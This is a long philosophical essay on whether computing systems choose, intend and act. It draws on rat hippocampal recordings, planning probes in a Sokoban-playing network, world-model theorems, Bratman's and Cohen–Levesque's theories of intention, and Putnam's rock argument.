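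Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded such sequences in an open arena. *Wandering tales* recounts that the rats were familiar with 36 locations and had learned that one held a reward. Before a rat set off for the reward, its place cells produced brief sequences that tended strongly to run from the rat's current position to the goal. The rats could start from randomly chosen places and find routes they had never travelled, so the sequences can't all have been replays of past trips.

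In many experiments of this kind, each goal has its own route, so it is hard to tell whether a sequence reflects the destination or only the route. More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* examined the three seconds before animals left their starting points, while they were standing still. Sequences in this period already distinguished the destinations the animals were about to visit.

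A different kind of look-ahead occurs while a rat is moving. Its hippocampus has a theta rhythm of about eight cycles a second. In 2020, Kay and colleagues reported that as a rat approaches a fork, its place cells can represent the left path in one cycle and the right path in the next. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review from the same group, adds that this alternation can continue over many cycles. If it is regular, the rat's brain represents each path about four times a second. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) describes similar alternation in the prefrontal cortex and proposes a circuit that would keep the possible futures separate.

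This is close to what McCarthy's theory of choice requires, since the rat's brain represents a path it will take and another it won't. But his theory also requires the system to compare the two and act on the result, which is harder to show. The hippocampus might represent both paths while another part of the brain chooses between them on other grounds. It might also represent a path because the rat has already decided to take it. For example, *Wandering tales* describes rats that had to alternate between left and right turns. As they ran in a wheel between trials, their hippocampal activity revealed which way they would turn next, but a memory of the last turn would be enough to explain this.

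If rats use the sequences to choose, we might expect the sequences to differ when rats choose badly, and *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports that they do. It also reports that the sequences represented more of the path ahead as rats learned where the reward was, on both correct and error trials. Such results are correlations, and inattention might cause both bad choices and unusual sequences.

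Interfering with the hippocampus is a more direct test. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* found that animals without a working hippocampus could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. So at least this kind of flexible navigation doesn't depend on hippocampal look-ahead. The hippocampus also carries another signal that could guide a rat. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that place cells fire more when the animal faces certain directions, and that these directions, drawn as arrows, converge near the goal. When the researchers moved the goal, the arrows shifted towards the new location. A rat could follow them one step at a time without simulating a route.

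The recordings therefore show that rat brains compute paths the animal has not yet taken, and sometimes alternate between several. I would be surprised if rats never used these paths when choosing where to go, but the evidence doesn't show whether they do.

A decisive experiment would replace one represented path with another and test whether the rat changed course. This is very difficult in a brain, but researchers can do it in an artificial network.

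### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

The standard way to make a machine look ahead is tree search. The program uses a model of the game to work out the position that each possible move would produce, then repeats this from each new position. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move with the best prospects. With 30 moves available at every turn, looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 positions, so the game-playing system MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising branches. Such programs look ahead because their designers gave them a search procedure.

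Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, with no built-in search procedure or explicit model of the game. It runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier work had shown that it solves more puzzles when given extra time, which suggests planning but might have another explanation.

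Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the activity for one square and had just 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activity.

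The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes seemed to grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows more accurately predicted what the network would later do. In some puzzles, the network began with a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked.

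The researchers then changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a longer one, where the network would normally take the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer route. An intervention succeeded if the network went on to solve the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers:

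| Layer | Player's route: plan pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: plan pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network is still finding a route even if the "never" pattern, which the researchers added again at every step, acts as an imaginary wall and doesn't edit a plan. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it follows them, because it comes mostly from examples in which the network seems to abandon a bad route. The timing of its development adds a little support, because the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes could read its plans reliably.

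Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a second game, but they leave open how common such planning is. They cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead in a chess-playing network, which fits McCarthy's conjecture about chess programs. Researchers have also looked for planning in language models, for example in how they prepare rhymes.

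### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically, in *General agents contain world models*, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

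The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, as when a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

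Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain result. If *n* is greater than 1, someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.5, *n* must be 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals.

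The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot will push it ten times. The robot can bet that the door will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times. If *r* is 6, the robot should bet on more than 6, since the chance of at most 6 openings is about 35%. If *r* is 7, it should bet on at most 7, since the chance of that is about 62%. A robot that always takes the better bet therefore switches bets when *r* goes from 6 to 7, and anyone who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on roughly 65% to 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

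The main theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover agents that care only about the next step. To open a door right now, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to work. The researchers proved that the behaviour of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also allows an agent to be badly wrong, in relative terms, about very rare events.

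The assumptions are strict, since real agents rarely see the whole state of their surroundings and often fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover an accurate model of the environment if the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

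The theorem's claim that an agent "contains" a model is weaker than it sounds. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every possible history would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the probabilities from its entries, yet a system that used the table would only look up its next action. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. The Sokoban experiments provide some of the missing evidence for planning, but only for one network in one game.

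Physical systems therefore do simulate the future, and in the Sokoban network the simulation helps determine what happens next. But agency requires more than simulation. Kelvin's tide predictor also computed the future, but it had no preference about the tides and no way to affect them. Nor does every action require simulation, since the people in the two-step task relied more on which choices had been rewarded before than on looking ahead. Unlike the tide predictor, the Sokoban network makes moves, and its planned route guides them. Whether that route amounts to an intention depends on what an intention does besides represent a possible future.

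## What turns a computed choice into an intention and an action?

In McCarthy's account, choosing ends when the comparison returns an action. If the courier robot runs the comparison at the depot, it gets "route B". If it runs the comparison again a minute later, it starts over, and the earlier answer makes no difference. Someone who intends to take route B, by contrast, has stopped asking which way to go, watches for the turning, and won't agree to meet a friend on route A at the same time. She may have formed the intention yesterday. So an intention has to last and to affect what happens between the choice and the action.

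### What intentions are for

Michael Bratman's account of intention starts from the fact that thinking takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out its best action afresh at every instant, but a real agent has to settle some questions in advance and reason from those decisions.

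Suppose a woman decides to read a certain book today. Her intention has four effects on her later reasoning:

- It settles a question. She no longer weighs reading the book against everything else she could do today.
- It sets problems about means. She needs a copy, so she has to decide between the library and the bookshop. If she picks the bookshop, she has to decide how to get there and how to pay.
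- It rules out conflicting options. If she means to pay in cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch.
- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the matter whenever something else looks attractive.

She can leave much of the plan undecided. If she has decided only to buy the book, she can still have an expensive lunch, because she could pay for the book by card. Bratman and colleagues think plans should be partial, since an agent can't foresee enough to make detailed plans for the distant future worthwhile.

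The woman can want both to read all day and to swim all day without any fault in her reasoning, but if she plans to do both, she has made a mistake. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks rationality requires people to keep their plans consistent and work out how to carry them out, so someone who ignores these requirements reasons badly about what to do.

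Some philosophers, including David Velleman, think an intention might be a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that this hardly matters to the designer of an artificial agent, who has reason enough to represent intentions and mere desires separately if they have different roles. A functionalist can make a similar argument about people.

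### Programs that keep plans

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design for a program, later known as IRMA. Programs of this type have a "belief-desire-intention" architecture. IRMA stores beliefs, desires and a set of intentions organised into plans, along with a library of recipes for getting things done. One process generates means to ends the program has already adopted, and another generates options when circumstances change. A filter discards the options that conflict with existing plans. A deliberation process compares the rest, and the option it selects becomes a new intention, which helps to filter later options.

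If a courier built this way intends to deliver a parcel at noon and someone asks it to collect another across town at the same time, the filter discards the request without working out what it would be worth. But the courier should reconsider if the request is to carry medicine in an emergency. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, a list of conditions under which a conflicting option goes to deliberation anyway. The courier may still keep its original plan after deliberating. Even with the override, it will sometimes discard an option that it would have preferred if it had compared the two.

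How readily should an agent reconsider? Cariani describes experiments in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Ringuette had their agent reconsider only if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*.

If *v* is 50 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 100 points, it ignores a new hole worth 130 but stops to consider one worth 160. In a variant by Kinny and Georgeff, agents that reconsidered only after finishing did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating. When the world changed very fast, agents that reconsidered at every step did best.

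These results raise a doubt about whether a fast enough computer would need intentions at all. Pollack and Ringuette accept that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. Cariani answers that many ordinary tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended for brute computation. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, note that Bratman thinks people also need plans to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions, which has little to do with speed. Even a robot that computes quickly would inconvenience anyone waiting to meet it if it changed its route whenever its estimates shifted by a minute.

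### Choice with commitment

Bratman described the roles of intention in ordinary language. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave a logical definition that specifies how an agent is committed to a goal by stating when it can drop it. The version below follows Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, who write CHOOSE where the original has GOAL. It first defines a persistent goal and then uses it to define an intention:

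P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) ≡ CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) )

INTEND(*x*, *a*) ≡ P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*))

BEL stands for belief and □ for "always". CHOOSE(*x*, *p*) means that *p* holds in every course of events that *x* has selected from those it believes possible. The question mark tests whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then".

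An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has chosen that *p* will come true later, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and won't give up this choice until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action immediately after believing that it was about to do it. The requirement that the agent believe it is about to act excludes flukes. If the courier drops its parcel by accident and the parcel lands on the right doorstep, the courier hasn't done what it intended.

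The definition also partly solves a well-known puzzle about side effects. A patient intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. If she learns that the dentist now uses a good anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and still goes. She gave up the painful future without thinking that pain had become impossible, so pain was never her persistent goal. The definition works less well for a patient who expects pain right up to the moment she feels it, because her "choice" of a painful future lasts as long as a persistent goal would. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains.

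Munindar Singh found other faults in the theory. For example, it implies that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, and she has just done it. Creel and colleagues fix this by requiring that an agent intend an action for the sake of an outcome. A lumberjack can then intentionally swing his axe twice, because he wants a deeper cut the second time.

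Defining commitment by what happens later creates a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer wipes the courier's memory an hour after it sets out. The courier's goal ends, although it never came to believe that it had delivered the parcel or that delivery was impossible. Under the definition, it never had a persistent goal, so it never intended to deliver anything. It is more natural to say that it did intend to and then lost the intention. A better definition would require only that the agent have a state that normally keeps the goal in place. The memory-wipe case thus supports Bratman's view that intention is a distinct state. Given that view, as Meyer and colleagues remark, it is surprising that a formal version of his theory defines intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action.

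### The climber's grip

Even a lasting intention can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and the thought of loosening his hold so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy his desire, but he didn't drop the man intentionally, and the loosening wasn't an action at all. Davidson was pessimistic about spelling out what causing a movement "in the right way" excludes, and he suggested treating the standard theory as giving only necessary conditions for action.

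The same problem could arise in a robot. Suppose a robot arm is holding a crate, and its planner stores the intention to release the crate. Normally, a controller then opens the fingers. In a faulty robot, storing the intention causes an electrical surge that cuts power to the grip, and the crate falls.

A computationalist might reply that the surge isn't a step in the program, and require every step from the intention to the movement to be a computation. This requirement rules out the surge but doesn't solve the general problem. A programmer could write a panic routine that opens the fingers whenever a variable called "danger" gets too high, and storing the intention to release the crate could push the variable over the limit. Every step would then be a computation, yet the crate would fall for the same sort of reason as the climber's partner.

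A better repair appeals to guidance. A model of human motor control described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how guidance could work. When the motor system issues a command, it uses a copy of the command to predict the resulting movement. It compares the predicted path with both the intended path and the path the senses detect, then uses any mismatch to adjust the movement.

This can be stated in computational terms. Let *g*(*t*) be the position that the plan specifies at time *t*, and let *y*(*t*) be the position that the system predicts or senses. The error is

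*e*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) − *y*(*t*).

A movement is guided by a plan if the plan supplies *g*, the system's commands depend on *e*, and those commands would have reduced the error if something had disturbed the movement. We could test the robot by wedging one of its fingers. A controller carrying out the plan would push harder, but the surge and the panic routine would not compensate. The climber fails a similar test because, if one of his hands had stuck to the rope, his nervousness would not have worked it free.

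The definition avoids the phrase "in the right way", but it leaves some questions open. It doesn't say how large a disturbance the system must be able to correct, and some movements, such as a snap of the fingers, may be over before any correction arrives. Deviant cases can also arise within the loop. Suppose a scientist reads the climber's intention from his brain and opens his hands by remote control, correcting every error. The movement is guided very well, but by the scientist. To exclude this case, we have to require that the loop belong to the agent, which means deciding where the agent ends. That is difficult, but it is a more specific problem than the one we started with.

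Guidance is not sufficient for intentional action. A thermostat also corrects errors, and the encyclopedia distinguishes merely purposeful activity, such as a spider's, from intentional action. Someone can also guide his body and still bring about the result he intended by accident. Suppose a man driving to his uncle's house, intending to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He guided the car and got the result he wanted, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Intentional action therefore also requires the result to come about roughly as the plan specified. A program can check this by comparing its plan with a record of what happened. The match can be closer or looser, and our judgements about intentional action also seem to be a matter of degree.

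### Where is the agent?

In the repaired causal account, beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which guides a movement. Some philosophers object that this describes a series of events inside a person but leaves out the person doing anything. O'Brien's worry that a computer might be only a place where causes interact is the same objection applied to machines.

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, argues that adding more mental states to the account can't help. One of her arguments is about refraining. One woman decides not to take a chocolate and leaves her arm where it is. Another lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. Both do something intentionally, but there is no bodily movement for their desires to cause. Someone who wants revenge on a producer might also spoil the show either by drugging the star or by staying at home. "She wanted revenge" explains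 both equally well, although only the first involves a movement to explain.

This is a good objection to defining actions as movements, but it does less damage to a computational account. A machine table can specify "no output" as the response to an input, and it explains the silence as well as it would a sound. Bratman's filter also provides a mechanism for refraining, since an intention to eat no chocolate can rule out eating it whenever the option comes up. Randolph Clarke defends the standard theory similarly, arguing that people who intentionally omit something usually have an intention not to act that plays a causal role.

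Hornsby's other, deeper argument is that when we ask why someone offered a friend an aspirin, we want to learn something about her, not why an event of aspirin-offering took place. Hornsby thinks the standard story mistakes the state a person is in, such as wanting to help, for an item inside the person that acts on other items. She may be right about what we usually want to know. But we can also ask how wanting to help made the woman's hand move to the medicine cupboard, and answering that doesn't compete with explaining why she helped.

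Velleman accepts part of the objection. He observes that people can disown the desires that move them, as when someone acts on an urge and feels that it wasn't really him, and concludes that desires and beliefs alone don't amount to the agent taking part. He therefore looks for a state, with nothing supernatural about it, that plays the agent's role and that the agent can't disown. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who steps back to criticise that desire is looking for reasons to reject it, so he is still acting on it. Bratman instead proposes policies about which desires to treat as reasons. He thinks these represent the agent's own standpoint because they help to unify a person's life over time.

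In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby rejects Velleman's task of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". She thinks we should look at the agent's place in the world instead. Alfred Mele, who defends the standard theory, also thinks the search is misguided. He argues that a desire can't literally be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He thinks a person who acts on a disowned urge still takes part, but in a defective way.

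Mele's answer is the most convincing. If there is an agent, it is the whole system, because no part of a courier robot is the courier, just as no part of a person is the person. List gives a similar answer to the question of whether free will would belong to the computer or to its software. He says it would belong to the choice-making system that the computer implements, as a person's free will belongs to the person and not to the brain. Velleman's proposal still helps describe a more reflective kind of agency. The courier doesn't have the capacity he describes, but a program that could examine its goals and suspend the ones it found no reason to keep would have something like it.

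### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A spectator has to watch the woman to find out that she is raising her arm for a taxi, but she knows it without looking up or inferring it from the feeling in her shoulder.

A computational counterpart would be a system that reports its action by consulting the plan that guides the action. Suppose two automated couriers both report "I am taking route B". The first bases its report on its satellite position, as any observer could, and the second on its current intention. If the second courier turns out to be on route A, the engineer should correct its driving, because it intended to take B. If the first turns out to be on route A, the mistake is in its report.

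A report read out from a plan counts as knowledge only if the plan controls the movement well enough to make the report trustworthy. If someone has lifted the second courier off its wheels, its report is false, and if this happens often, the report is unreliable even when it's true. Cohen and Levesque's definition includes part of this requirement, since the agent must believe that it is about to act. But the definition places no condition on where the belief comes from, so an agent that predicted its own behaviour from years of statistics would satisfy that clause.

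Defenders of Anscombe could object that this turns practical knowledge into very fast inner observation. They have a point if the courier's report comes from a separate module that inspects the plan and could misread it. The objection is weaker if the same stored state both steers the robot and produces the report, because the report then doesn't depend on inspecting the plan.

Human self-knowledge isn't always direct either. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people explained their behaviour by citing reasons that could not have been the real ones. They concluded that such reports rest on self-interpretation. But their evidence concerns why people acted. A person who is wrong about why she is hailing a taxi may still know, without looking, that she is hailing one.

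### Which state makes the difference?

The causal account assumes that the intention causes the movement. A critic can say that the physical state of the brain or chip does all the causing, and that "intention" is just a convenient label for that state.

List answers with a test for difference-making. When he votes "yes" in a committee, his intention to do so is a difference-making cause of his arm's going up if two things are true:

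1. If he hadn't had the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
2. If he had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, he would also have raised his arm.

The exact state of his neurons tends to fail the first condition. If a few neurons had fired a little differently, he would still have intended to vote "yes", and his arm would still have gone up. So although neurons implement the intention, the intention is a better candidate for the cause than their exact state. The same reasoning applies to the courier. If the electrical charges on its chip had been slightly different, its memory would still have held "route B", and it would still have taken that route.

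According to List, an AI system has causal control over its actions if the best explanation of what it does sometimes refers to its representations and goals, rather than always to the underlying algorithm. The Sokoban experiments are relevant to this test because changing the network's represented route usually changed the route it took. In a simple program that stores its destination in one labelled variable, the two kinds of explanation may differ little, which makes the test less informative.

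The test can identify which state makes the difference, but not whether that state does so by guiding the movement. If the climber's nerves fail every time he thinks of dropping someone, his wish meets both conditions. His hands would have held without the wish, and they would also have loosened in similar circumstances if he had it. The faulty robot passes the test for the same reason. A causal theory of action therefore needs to require guidance as well as difference-making.

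### Borrowed agency

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the real agent is the engineer. A robot's purposes come from its design, so its actions might be only an extension of its designer's. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, compares this with the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and examines an argument that he considers particularly potent, which Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. In outline, her argument is:

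1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines can't have such a perspective.
4. So machines can't be agents.

Baker based the second premise on the view that to intend to do A is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". The "I" matters because no description can replace it. For example, Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Baker supported the third premise by arguing that rules can only turn third-person information into more third-person information, none of which entails "and that's me".

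Berkich mainly attacks the second premise. On Davidson's account, the agent must believe that her action will serve her end. That belief has to be about her, but she needn't think of herself as "I". Berkich imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger might kill him before he could climb it. Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone, without any concept of itself.

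A robot can have self-representation of this modest kind. It can't use a map of a building to work out which way to turn unless the map also marks the robot's own position, and the marker is useful only if it moves when the robot does and affects how the robot steers. This doesn't make the robot self-conscious, and Berkich doesn't claim it does. He thinks it would be daft, at present, for an engineer to say that there is something it is like to be her robot.

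He also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a toy car he describes, which follows a route set by whoever cut the notches in its plastic disk. But a machine can also take in information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or write new programs based on what it has found, as if the car could recut its own disk when it met an obstacle.

Berkich's main example is the pair of Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes by their slopes and obstacles, and picked one. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits it would take further argument to show that beliefs and desires can be computed at all.

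Engineers chose the rovers' destinations, but nobody on Earth chose their path around a particular rock. In Bratman's terms, the engineers supplied the end and the rover worked out the means. People often act on ends set by others too. A driver whose employer sends her to the airport still forms her own intention to take the ring road, and the trip is still her action. That someone else set a goal is therefore a poor reason to deny that a system acts on it, although it may matter a great deal in deciding who is responsible for the result.

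## Does running a program amount to acting?

A Mars rover compares possible paths and then drives along one. Engineers could run the same planning program on an office computer, with simulated slopes and wheels. The program would make the same comparisons and return the same path, but nothing would move on Mars. If being an agent just means implementing the right computation, the office computer seems to be as much an agent as the rover.

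### Storms, sums and deliveries

In 1980, John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. He thought the same was true of simulated minds. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) adds that a simulated kidney does not filter blood, and Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, observes that a chip simulating photosynthesis does not make glucose. Both 2026 works are about consciousness, but the objection also applies to action, since a simulated agent may not actually do anything.

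The usual reply is that simulating some activities is the same as doing them. If a program simulates an adding machine and we give it 17 and 25, it produces 42, which is their actual sum. Someone who loses to a simulated chess player has lost a game of chess. Rain has to be water, but addition and chess are defined by rules, so any process that follows those rules counts as adding or playing chess.

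Lerchner's discussion of the heart helps with less obvious cases. He says a mechanical heart reproduces only one selected function, because it pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a living heart does. Still, it does pump blood, whereas a computer simulation of a heart doesn't. Something can therefore do a job without duplicating the organ that usually does it, so the question is whether deliberation is a job that computation can do.

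On McCarthy's account, a program that simulates deliberation really deliberates, just as a program that simulates addition really adds. The courier deliberates by computing a value of 2 for route A and 5 for route B and returning B, and a courier in a simulated town does exactly the same. A critic has to say what else deliberation requires. The obvious candidates are understanding the options or having something at stake in them.

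Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, propose a stricter test, under which a system instantiates a process only if it is that very physical process. The test works well for storms but fails for addition, since an abacus and a pocket calculator both add despite having almost nothing physical in common. It gives the right answer only for things we already define by their physical make-up, so it can't show that deliberation is one of them.

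Simulating movement doesn't move anything in the world, just as simulating rain doesn't make anything wet. When a simulated courier completes its round, every real parcel is still at the depot. The simulation lacks a connection to the world, since the same program would deliver parcels if an engineer linked it to a real robot's cameras and wheels. Similarly, a flood-forecasting program can keep a village dry if its output controls a sluice gate.

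Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish implementation from external simulation, in which an observer interprets one system's states as representing another's. The office computer simulates the ground on Mars and implements the comparison of paths. So the fact that the ground isn't real doesn't show that the computer isn't really comparing paths.

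Lerchner thinks connecting a program to sensors and motors doesn't make it act. Sensors turn physical forces into numbers, the program manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. In his view, the program is still as cut off from the world as before, just as a weather model doesn't become the atmosphere when it receives live data. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a 2026 forum post, replies that a signal in a robot can close a gripper, which changes the world as surely as a nerve signal that lifts a coffee cup.

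That is true, but Lerchner can accept it and say the voltage closed the gripper, whatever the signal was supposed to mean. By List's test for difference-making, though, the cause is the stored command, not its exact voltage. It remains open whether the stored state means "close" to anyone but the engineer. Lerchner's argument therefore gives little reason to deny that a connected program makes things happen, though it may give some reason to doubt that the program intends them.

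Acting doesn't always require a body. The Sokoban network pushes no physical boxes, but it does solve Sokoban puzzles, because the rules of the puzzle define what counts as a push. People also resign chess games and accept contracts by sending messages. A program whose messages count under the relevant rules can do these things too, or at least bring about the same results.

### Putnam's rock

Bishop and Nasuto reply that the calculator in the example adds only because we interpret some of its states as numbers. If they are right, no system computes anything by itself, and whether something is an agent would depend on who is interpreting it.

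The most striking argument for this conclusion comes from Putnam, who eventually rejected functionalism. In 1988, he argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which works as follows for a rock:

1. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
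2. Divide the period into seven minutes, and call the ranges of states that the rock passes through *s1*, *s2* and so on up to *s7*.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
4. Let *a* be the condition of being in *s1*, *s3*, *s5* or *s7*, and let *b* be the condition of being in *s2*, *s4* or *s6*.
5. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

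If we instead label *s1* "predict the result of route A", *s2* "predict the result of route B" and *s3* "choose B", the rock has picked a route. Searle similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him would count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. If implementing a computation is enough for agency and every rock implements every computation, then rocks are agents.

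One problem with the rock example is that the rock contributes nothing to the computation. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, another forum post, points out that the whole numbers would work just as well, since we could pair 1 with the first step of any program, 2 with the second, and so on. Such a mapping only lists the steps. Whoever writes it must already know what the program does, so nobody could use the rock to find out which route to take.

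Chalmers objects that, as with Block's bucket of water, the labels fit only what actually happened. The automaton may also have rules for states it never entered during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every rule taking P to Q, *any* physical state paired with P would lead to one paired with Q, even if the system never enters that first state.

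### How much structure is enough?

Chalmers found that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays as we set it). Each setting of the dial gives a new series of states, which we can pair with the parts of the automaton that the first series did not cover. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state leads to only one other, whereas people would have acted differently if they had seen or heard something different.

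Putnam's argument is harder to make for automata with inputs, but a weaker version still works. A system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that has the same pattern of inputs and outputs as the system. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs 0. With a record and a dial, it implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

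This would be a serious problem for McCarthy, who thought that whether a system chooses depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. A courier could have a lookup table so complete that it always does what a route-comparing courier would do. If it also kept a log of its inputs and had a dial, it would count as comparing routes.

Chalmers's solution requires each state to have internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The comparing courier might have one region of memory for the minutes that route A takes and another for the damage on that route. If we change only the stored damage from 1 to 0, the value of A should rise from 2 to 10, and the courier should switch from B to A. The lookup courier's log has no region that we could change to produce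 this effect.

A fake could pass even this test if each part recorded the state of every other part at each step. But a fake with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. So the argument holds only as a claim about what is logically possible. Chalmers would like to exclude these giant fakes too, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

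*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) falls back on the more modest claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of a program. A trace is the series of states that the program actually goes through on one run. This claim matters if a mind depends only on what actually happens. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences.

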